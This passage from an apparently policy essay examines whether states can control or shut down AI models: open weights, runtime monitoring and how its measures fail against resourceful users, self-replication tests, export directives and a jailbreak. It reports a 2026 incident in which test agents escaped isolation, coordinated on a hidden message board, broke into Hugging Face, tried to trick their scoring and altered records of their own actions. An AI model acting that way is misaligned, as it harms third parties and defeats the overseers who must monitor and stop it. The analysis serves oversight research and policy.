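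A regulator can also stop a company's AI service while the model's weights remain available. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main model, so anyone could still run it elsewhere.

Developers can set their own conditions on how people use a model, as Moonshot did in its licence for K3. Such terms matter to companies whose lawyers review them, but others can easily ignore them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's terms forbade military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to take the model back.

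Most of the law that applies to individuals is older than the models. British law has treated realistic computer-made images of child abuse like photographs since the 1990s. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into such images. The charges did not depend on which program he used or where he got it.

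Some offences apply before any harm occurs. The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a program or data intending that someone use it for hacking, and a set of weights is data. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, goes further by making it an offence to possess, make, adapt or supply a tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence covers an altered model on someone's disk even if the police find no images, but not the ordinary image model that was altered to make it.

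An offence of this kind allows authorities to identify and punish some holders, and it gives respectable sites a reason to remove the files. It does not help police find private copies, which they will usually discover when they seize a computer for another reason or when the owner tries to trade with an undercover officer.

How much this matters depends on the harm. Most people who would make fake nude pictures of a classmate have a good deal to lose, and the threat of prosecution may deter many of them even if the police catch few. Someone planning mass murder may not expect to survive it, so the same threat may not deter them. British law punishes preparation for terrorism with up to life in prison, but the police can stop an attack only if they learn of the plan in time.

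### The case for releasing weights anyway

On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot released K3, a group of technology companies published an open letter against banning open weights. CBS News initially reported "more than 70" signatories. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they dispute that a ban is the right response.

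Part of their case is economic. A university or a small company can build on a published model without paying to train one, and can move it to another supplier if prices rise. The developer cannot later withdraw the model, which benefits a hospital or factory that has built its work around it. The owner of a hosted model, by contrast, can change or remove it. Many of the signatories would also profit from open models because they sell the chips and cloud services used to run them, which is a reason to check their claims but does not make those claims wrong.

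The letter also claims that openness improves safety, as it has for software, because more people can look for faults. The comparison is only partly convincing. A fault in a web server endangers the person running it, so they want it fixed. A model's safeguards mostly protect other people, and someone who has removed them on purpose will not install better ones. Researchers may still learn things from open weights that make the next model safer, as O'Brien and colleagues did by publishing theirs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, thought it "at least as likely" that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop.

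The signatories make a stronger case when they say that defenders need capable models of their own, as Hugging Face had just found. Earlier in July it had discovered an intrusion, later traced to OpenAI's own agents, and wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried leading hosted models. The work required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the attacker's data or the stolen passwords outside the company. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open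 models when the two companies made contact.

The episode attracted more attention than the intrusion itself, according to Fortune (2026). It is good evidence that a model nobody else can restrict is sometimes the only one available to a defender at short notice, but weaker evidence that every powerful model should be public. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, explicitly declined to use it as an argument against safeguards on hosted ones. Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected security firms access to their strongest models for defensive work. Such an arrangement could have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would have needed it in place beforehand and would still have had to send its secrets to another company.

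Uren opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models, but expects fewer to be released. He thinks such models will soon be capable of attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and doubts that Beijing will let Chinese companies give them to everyone. Reports in July suggested that the Chinese government was considering export controls on new open-weight models. Such controls would not stop anyone who has already downloaded GLM 5.2 or K3 from using them, for defence or attack.

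## Can the machines that run a model be found and switched off?

A copied file does nothing until someone loads it onto a computer. A state that cannot recall the copies of Kimi K3 might still find the machines that run them. How hard that is depends largely on how big the machines have to be.

### The hardware a copy needs

The 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot AI reports for K3 would fill 1.4 terabytes, or 18 H100s, at 4 bits each, but the published file is somewhat larger. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured it at 1,561 gigabytes. Since

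1,561 ÷ 80 ≈ 19.5

the weights alone take up 20 H100s. More than half of the difference comes from the number format. According to Moonshot's model card the weights are in MXFP4, in which each block of 32 four-bit weights shares an extra 8-bit number that sets their scale. That works out at 4.25 bits per weight, or about 1.49 terabytes. The rest is probably parts of the network that Moonshot left unrounded.

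A running model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and K3 accepts up to a million tokens at a time. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a free program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. Each of these has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight hold the file with about 700 gigabytes to spare, and they fit in one server. AMD (2026) reports that it got K3 working on eight of its own chips. Hyperstack used 32 of the older H100s, in four machines, for $64 an hour. Northflank (2026), another hosting company, notes that Moonshot itself recommends 64 chips or more. The figures differ because eight chips are enough for a small team, while a business with thousands of customers needs many more.

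All of these numbers are tiny compared with those for a training run. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train its largest Llama model could run 512 copies of K3 in Hyperstack's arrangement. Eight B300s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, so an electricity company would notice nothing unusual if a customer ran K3 in a warehouse.

K3's design could also allow it to run slowly without AI chips. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which is about 55 gigabytes of weights. Large database servers can have two terabytes of ordinary memory and read several hundred gigabytes from it per second. With suitable software, such a server could in principle produce a few tokens a second. That is too slow to be useful to a business, but might be enough for one person who is willing to wait for an answer.

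An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up 4 gigabytes, small enough to fit in an ordinary laptop's memory. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory can produce about 25 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Once the file is on the disk, the model runs without an internet connection.

The police would therefore find it much easier to trace people who run K3 than people who run the small model. Anyone who runs K3 at a useful speed has either bought a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars or rented one, so a seller or rental company knows who they are. There are many such customers, but a state could at least write to all the suppliers. Nobody could draw up a list of people who might run the small model, since it would include nearly everyone with a recent computer. If a state bans a small model, it can punish the people it catches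 with it, much as it can under laws on possession of abuse-image tools, but no authority can switch the model off.

### Who runs open-weight models, and what they can see

Nobody has a full count of who runs open-weight models, because a downloaded model doesn't send usage data to its developer. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different hosts, found that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic by late 2025. Its customers are mostly programmers who like to compare options, so the share for the whole market may well be lower. Private machines are even harder to count. In January 2026, researchers at two security firms, SentinelOne and Censys, reported that about 175,000 computers in 130 countries were running Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models, and had been left open to strangers over the internet. Such a scan doesn't detect properly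 configured private servers.

How much an outsider can see depends on who runs the model. Some companies run a model and sell its answers. Moonshot does this with K3, and the large cloud companies and many specialist hosts do it with other developers' models. These hosts can read, filter and refuse requests, much as Anthropic can with Claude, but they can't stop a customer from going to another host.

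A company that only rents out machines sees less. It knows who pays, how many chips they use and how much data goes in and out, and it can turn the machines off. It normally doesn't inspect what its customers compute, and many would leave if it did. From the outside, 32 rented H100s answering questions about chemistry look much like 32 answering questions about tax. The debate over policing chips includes whether cloud companies should have to check who their customers are.

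Firms that run models on their own machines have no outside host. Uren gives three reasons for American companies to choose Chinese open-weight models: they are cheaper, they have proved capable at security work, and they can run on a company's own hardware. Hugging Face analysed the July intrusion on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in-house. A criminal who ran a model on their own machines would have the same privacy.

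### Twenty ways to govern a running model

*Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, is the most systematic survey of what a regulator could demand while a model is running. Ansari lists 20 measures, of which six monitor what the system does, seven check that the monitoring is accurate, and seven enforce limits. He rates how ready each one is, based mostly on documents from four big providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon).

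| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (15) | Token counts per request; separate counts of reasoning and cached tokens; region that served a request; account identity and request logs | Signed records of an agent's tool calls; reports of capability tests; logs of documents retrieved; inspection of the model's written reasoning | Access by licence; output filters; limits on where the model runs; rate limits; rules on agents' actions; isolated environments for tools; suspension and shutdown |
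| Near-term, 2 to 3 years (2) | Classifying work by which parts of the model are active | Proof from secure hardware that a stated model ran | |
| Requires research, 5 to 10 years (2) | | Mathematical proof of the computation; hardware certificate for every output | |
| Speculative (1) | Energy and cost per request | | |

The 15 measures in the top row got their rating because at least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology, usually for its own commercial reasons, so a regulator who wanted any of them could have it soon. Providers count tokens to bill customers. Anthropic limits its newest paying customers to 50 requests a minute and its largest standard accounts to 4,000, mainly to share out capacity. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though approved customers can have their content left out, and Google keeps its logs for 90 days. Anthropic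 has a written procedure for slowing, suspending and then ending a customer's access.

The measures lower down fail for different reasons. Secure hardware that can prove which program is running already exists, but none of the four providers lets customers use it to check which model produced an answer. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology. Mathematical proofs work for small models, but for a leading model they would raise the cost of each answer far beyond what anyone would pay. Nobody measures the energy each request uses as a means of control.

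Ansari notes that "currently deployable" means only that the technology is in use. He assesses separately whether it would work against someone trying to get round it, using 12 imagined opponents that combine three levels of resources with four roles: the developer, the company deploying the model, the user, and someone who retrains the weights. Against a user with few resources, 13 of the 20 measures are adequate. Six are adequate against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that deploys the model itself, none is adequate and 17 are useless, because the state can run the model on its own machines, outside the platforms that keep the logs and apply the filters.

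Retraining defeats protections inside the model, as it did with Meta's and Google's models in the Financial Times test. Controls outside the weights, such as separate filters or account suspensions, can still work afterward as long as whoever retrained the model doesn't also run the platform.

The exact scores should be read with some caution, because one author assigned them and a second rater checked only seven of the 20 readiness ratings, agreeing on five. A few are also debatable. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit against a hostile state because, he argues, it would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state with its own data centres would not. He also rates capability reports as adequate against people who retrain models, though he admits that such a person could skip the test or report on a different model.

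The larger pattern is convincing, and organizations much smaller than states can exploit the gap. At Hyperstack's price, running K3 around the clock costs about $46,000 a month, which a medium-sized company or a successful criminal gang can afford. Ansari rates commercial providers and treats self-hosted models as a limit on how far his ratings reach. He sees no shared way of monitoring a model on a private machine with no network operator, and falls back on controlling the chips.

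Rules about running models also have a political drawback, because they can affect anyone who types a question, while rules about training affect a few companies. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting, and considers it unsettled whether privacy laws would allow monitoring as detailed as enforcement needs.

### Agents on machines they were not given

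So far, somebody has always chosen to run the model and could choose to stop. The hardest case is an AI agent (a model connected to software that lets it take actions) that starts copies of itself on other people's computers.

An agent could copy itself in two ways. It could copy only the small program that directs it and keep sending requests to the model at the original provider, which could still cut it off. Or it could copy the weights as well, and then every machine that holds them is independent of the developer. For a model of K3's size, the agent would have to move 1.56 terabytes and find a server with at least eight of the newest chips. If the model is open-weight, the agent doesn't need to steal the weights, because anyone can download them.

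The UK's AI Security Institute has tested how close models are to doing this. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, cover four parts of the problem: getting money and computing power, getting the weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. The 20 groups of tasks, many with several levels of difficulty, run in controlled environments with stand-ins for real services. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the first round, passed more than half of the tasks in 15 of the groups when it had ten attempts at each task. It could rent machines from a cloud company and copy poorly guarded weights. Models had more trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

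Later that year the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025. These rates are for separate, simplified tasks, not for a model copying itself across the internet, which would require an agent to complete every step in turn. If there were four steps and the agent had an independent 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). Real companies also have security staff who notice intruders, and the institute thought the models of the time were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. However, an agent may get many attempts, and the models the institute tested are now more than a year old.

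### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, agents stayed active for days on another company's machines, though no one had told them to go there. OpenAI was testing how well several models, chiefly an unreleased one, could hack, and had given them fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports findings by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. According to the two groups, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program.

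OpenAI took a long time to notice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

- Late May: an internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet.
- 5 July: after an outage, security staff open an incident. Their repairs happen to wipe the message board, but the people in charge don't grasp what it was, and testing resumes.
- 8 July: the agents have rebuilt the board and are back on the internet.
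- 11 to 13 July: they break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it.
- 19 July: an alert about unusual use of credentials starts an investigation at OpenAI.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, and makes this public the next day.

According to Forlini, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

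Hugging Face, the victim, found the intruding agents before their operator did. Its software, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, picked out signs of the attack. The company then closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. That removed the agents from its own systems, but the company could not switch them off anywhere else. It didn't know which model was behind them, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight, so it had nobody to ask to shut them down.

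After OpenAI found out, it began stopping the test runs on 19 July and later quarantined the weights of the model most responsible. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent copied those weights to an outside machine, so the agents apparently still depended on a model that the company could turn off. It could not have done the same to an agent running on downloaded weights. The July incident is therefore little evidence of how hard it is to stop an AI that has copied itself, but it does show how long an AI can go unnoticed even when a single company owns the chips it runs on.

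OpenAI has since begun to require automated monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning when it tests them with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved those monitors using lessons from the incident, so they should do well on this case and may do less well on a different one. Some of the agents also put considerable work into altering the records of their own actions, so any record that an agent can reach is weak evidence of what it did.

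### What botnet takedowns suggest

Police have some experience shutting down software that runs on computers without their owners' consent, such as botnets. A botnet is a network of infected computers, often hundreds of thousands, that receive commands from a criminal's control servers. Police usually start with the servers rather than the infected computers.

In January 2021, police forces from eight countries, coordinated by Europol, seized the control servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to break into companies, at about the same time. They redirected the infected computers to police servers, which sent them an update that removed the program on 25 April. The computers' owners did not have to do anything, and most of them probably never knew. By November Emotet was back, because some of the people behind it were still free and could start again with new victims. Arrests help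 prevent this. Uren reports that when German and American authorities disrupted 200 servers of Kratos, a service for password thieves, in July 2026, Indonesian authorities also arrested its developer.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008, was harder to shut down because it had no fixed control server. Each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses a day and checked them for instructions. Security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses began registering or blocking these addresses in advance. The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 a day across more than 100 national and other domains, and the defenders blocked most of those too. The creators never made much use of the network, but millions of computers stayed infected for years.

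These operations worked because the infected machines could do little without orders. A copy of an AI agent that has its own weights can carry on alone, so seizing a control server would not stop it, and there may be no operator to arrest. The agent might also react to the takedown by moving to other machines, whereas Conficker's developers needed weeks to write a new version.

Defenders would have one advantage that they lack against botnets, which spread to any badly maintained home computer. A copy of K3 needs a server of the kind found in data centres to run at a useful speed, and owners watch these servers closely because the chips are expensive and usually busy. Running K3 on a stolen cloud account would add about $1,500 a day to the account holder's bill. An agent using a small model could hide in far more places but would be much less capable. How long this trade-off favours defenders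 depends on how fast small models improve.

### Shutting down many machines at once

Speed matters because one surviving copy can start others. On a 10-gigabit connection, common in data centres, K3's weights take about 21 minutes to transfer. Hyperstack had the model answering questions 11 minutes after starting the software. A copy could therefore be running on a prepared machine in roughly half an hour. OpenAI gives its staff about the same time to decide whether an alarm is real. If a shutdown took a day in each country, copies could move elsewhere before their machines were switched off.

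A coordinated shutdown would need several things arranged in advance. Somebody has to describe how to recognise the running model, for instance by the size of its files or the pattern of its network traffic, and share that description without alerting the agent. Each cloud company and data centre needs someone who answers at any hour and has the authority to disconnect a customer. After learning this over a weekend, Hugging Face arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day. Courts or ministries must be able to issue orders quickly in every country involved, since an American warrant does not cover a server in Malaysia. Machines also have to stay disconnected until someone has checked their backups, because the owner might otherwise restore the agent along with everything else.

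Even a narrow operation can harm innocent users. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order giving it control of more than 20 internet domains belonging to No-IP, a small company whose free service some criminals used to direct infected computers. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but its equipment couldn't handle the traffic. No-IP said that millions of innocent users lost their connections, and Microsoft returned the domains within days. Disconnecting a large data centre would do more harm, because hospitals, banks and shops share its machines with the target. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and postponing surgery in several countries, although Microsoft estimated that under 1 percent of all Windows computers were affected.

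In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a November 2025 paper for the American research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer considered three ways to respond if an AI had already spread worldwide and narrower measures had failed: detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue AI or crowd it off its machines. He concluded that all three might fail and that all risked enormous collateral damage. The pulse would destroy power grids along with computers. The internet has no single off switch because it is made up of thousands of separately owned networks. Shutting it down would also cut off the engineers trying to coordinate the response, while any copy already running on a server with its own power would keep running. An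 AI tool capable of defeating the rogue AI might itself be hard to remove.

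## Can the law act while the developer still holds the only copies?

While a developer holds the only copies of a model, a government only has to find one company and give it an order. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it restricted two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order is also the clearest test so far of whether a state can withdraw a model already in use.

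### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released the two models, which were versions of the same one, on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with filters that blocked requests resembling hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, for defending computer systems. At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the licence requirement covered transfers inside the United States as well as exports. It therefore also applied to foreigners living there, including some of Anthropic's staff.

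Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours, though its older models stayed available. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. CompuServe had done much the same in 1995 because it could not single out its German customers.

The cause was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had put its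 consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company complained the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a fair and open procedure. Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could produce the one piece of attack code, and all of them could, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but anyone with access to the same models and the Amazon report could repeat the tests.

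On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

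In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security. It trained a new filter that, by its own count, stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

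One letter took a product off the market in an evening, when by Anthropic's count hundreds of millions of people used it, and another letter restored it to named organisations. No government could do either with Kimi K3. But Anthropic was unusually easy to give orders to. It is American, had just filed papers to sell shares to the public, and obeyed at once, although it had turned down the earlier request. Lutnick has no such power over a developer whose staff, servers and money are all in China. He could punish it, but it could keep its model running.

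The directive also left similar capabilities available in other models. In a simulated cyber-attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and an earlier version of Mythos in three, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Within days of the order, Z.AI published the weights of GLM 5.2, which Hugging Face used against its intruders a month later. Transformer granted that an export control could gain some time. How much time depends on how far the withdrawn model is ahead of the best one still available.

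A government that often switches off hosted models gives customers a reason to move to models that nobody can switch off. Lawfare described how Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised a new model as free of the risk of export controls, and how even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to consider open-weight models. In the United States, the threat of an order was enough to influence OpenAI, which had not received one. It agreed to a request from the administration and first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved organisations, the law firm Steptoe reported.

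### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on export law, under which the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company immediately and privately by sending an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that officials had used such letters fairly often against chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. The regulations also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An export rule could therefore apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

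Anthropic's weights never left its servers, which makes it difficult to identify what was exported. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that might count as the export: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

The law applies most clearly to the weights, since whoever has them has the technology itself. But a rule about weights would affect only the few employees who handle them, and those employees might include the people who could fix the fault.

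The regulations are more likely to cover a model's answers, because they define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer might contain such information. Another essay in Just Security gives the example of a foreign user who gets an American model to write code for a missile's guidance system. But Lutnick's letter named two models and did not specify any kind of answer.

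On the remaining issue, access, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's case weak. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that someone who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received the technology, and that potential access does not count either. The department had also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the design or the code. The letter also cited a provision about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to citizens of every foreign country.

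According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that access is a slow form of transfer, because a competitor can use a model's answers for distillation. But the regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. With a lot of effort, a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like a program's source code from its machine-readable version. Even so, the deemed-export rule covers source code but not the machine-readable version.

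Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the argument for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses they exist to govern. This argument fits the law's purpose better than its wording. Members of the House of Representatives seem to have thought the wording fell short, because in January 2026 they passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote use. The bill had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Commerce had supported it, but by then had issued its own rule on remote use of AI chips.

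A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable directive on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so Anthropic never had to take the question to court. The critics seem to be right about the wording, but that made no difference in June, because a company facing possible criminal charges will rarely keep a model running while lawyers argue. A legally doubtful power may work quite well for a few weeks in an emergency, but it is a poor basis for rules that have to last for years, since sooner or later some company will have more to gain from suing than from settling.

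### American rules on releasing weights

Officials can reverse a mistaken decision about a hosted model, as Commerce did with Fable 5, but publishing weights is irreversible. A state that wants to influence whether weights are published therefore has to act beforehand. Well before the Fable affair, in January 2025, the Biden administration used its last days in office to issue the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also created an export category for weights called ECCN 4E091.

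The export controls described in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) required a licence to send a model's weights to any other country if the model had been trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That threshold is about 2.6 times the training compute of the largest Llama, and Commerce believed that no model had yet reached it. Officials would normally refuse a licence, except for certain allies.

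The rule also covered transfers outside the United States. According to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), a Chinese company that had trained its own model on chips under US control would have needed an American licence to transfer it to another company in China. It is hard to see how the US government could have enforced that requirement, or even found out about the transfer.

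ECCN 4E091 did not apply to published weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send a model's weights privately to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them online for anyone to download. The category also left out any unpublished model trained with less computation than the most powerful published one. If any developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every unpublished model trained with fewer would have been exempt, however dangerous it was.

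This makes some sense, because guarding a file does little good if foreigners can download an equivalent one. Reddie also gives the practical reason that nobody can contain weights after publication. But that is a reason for giving up on controlling copies that are already public, and it does not explain why a developer should be free to publish the first copy without asking permission.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, until Commerce removed it through the chip rule of November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the chip rule's statement that the earlier rule "has never been enforced". When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still had a category for weights, but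 he was not using it. He restricted remote use of a model, for which the regulations had no category.

In August 2026 the White House decided to leave open-weight models out of its voluntary checks on AI models. If the aim is to catch dangerous models in time, open-weight models should take priority, because Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 in under three weeks, but Moonshot cannot add one to the copies of K3 that other people hold. The decision is easier to defend as industrial policy. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models and would have had little reason to volunteer, so the checks would have fallen mainly on their American competitors.

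The US government has shown more interest in pressuring those Chinese companies. In July, Uren thought it seemed certain to add some of them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to sell controlled goods to. Being listed can make a company's next model harder to train. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a model is published, but only at certain chokepoints.

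### China's Announcement 48

China has gone further towards licensing the release itself. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal is in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), usually called Announcement 48. Developers would be barred from exporting the prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export the restricted ones.

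Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by a Beijing law firm, explains how the draft picks out large models. Any one of three conditions is enough:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model meets a test for being at the world's leading level, which the draft ties to its rank on leaderboards.

The controls would cover finished weights, important intermediate copies saved during training, source code, the design of the network, and methods for training models or running them faster.

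Kimi K3 shows why the draft has more than one condition. It uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the usual rule Moonshot would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP only by training it on

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

or more than four times as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B. K3 is therefore probably below the limit on computation. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is well above the limit on size. A developer could get under that limit by building a smaller network and training it for longer, but the result might then be caught by its leaderboard rank, if it were any good.

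The draft's export rules also depend on what data a model was trained on. Chinese law gives special protection to "core data", which bears on national security, and to a broader class of "important data". A developer could not export a model trained on core data and would need a licence to export one trained on important data, even if the data itself stayed in China. One exception applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and the model meets further conditions, such as not reproducing that data in its answers. Another covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. A regulator would have trouble checking any of this from the model's weights, so it would depend heavily on the developer's own records.

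Other entries concern how the technology is used. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists among the prohibited technologies certain systems that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and high-performance AI agents used in defence or core government systems.

The draft is milder than it looks from these lists, for three reasons. It excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so the ministries are not trying to recall K3. It also excludes model services, so Moonshot could still serve users abroad from its own servers. MOFCOM has also proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, for models that Chinese companies run on their own cloud servers abroad, and for some joint research.

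How much control an automatic licence gives depends on details that MOFCOM has not fully published. If officials must grant every application, they learn of a release in advance but cannot stop it. If they can take a model off the automatic route because it looks dangerous or because the government wants to keep it in the country, they can block the release of the next model like K3. Even advance notice is more than the American rule on weights would have provided.

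| | Foreigners use a hosted model | Developer sends unpublished weights abroad | Developer publishes weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 (never enforced) | Not covered | Licence above 10²⁶ operations | Exempt |
| US directive of June 2026 (two models, lifted after 18 days) | Licence | Licence | Not at issue |
| Announcement 48 (draft) | Excluded | Licence, or a ban for some models | Automatic licence proposed |

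One part of Announcement 48 is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports that were already under way. The duty applies when they transfer ownership, license a technology for use abroad or come under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. They must report the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. A developer that puts weights on a download site licenses them to the whole world and cannot name the recipients. Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies must register, and an open release is an obvious example of this uncertainty.

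The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 3 December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the changes as proposals. Until the ministries issue the final catalogue, Chinese developers have to register listed exports but do not need the new licences.

### Weights and free speech

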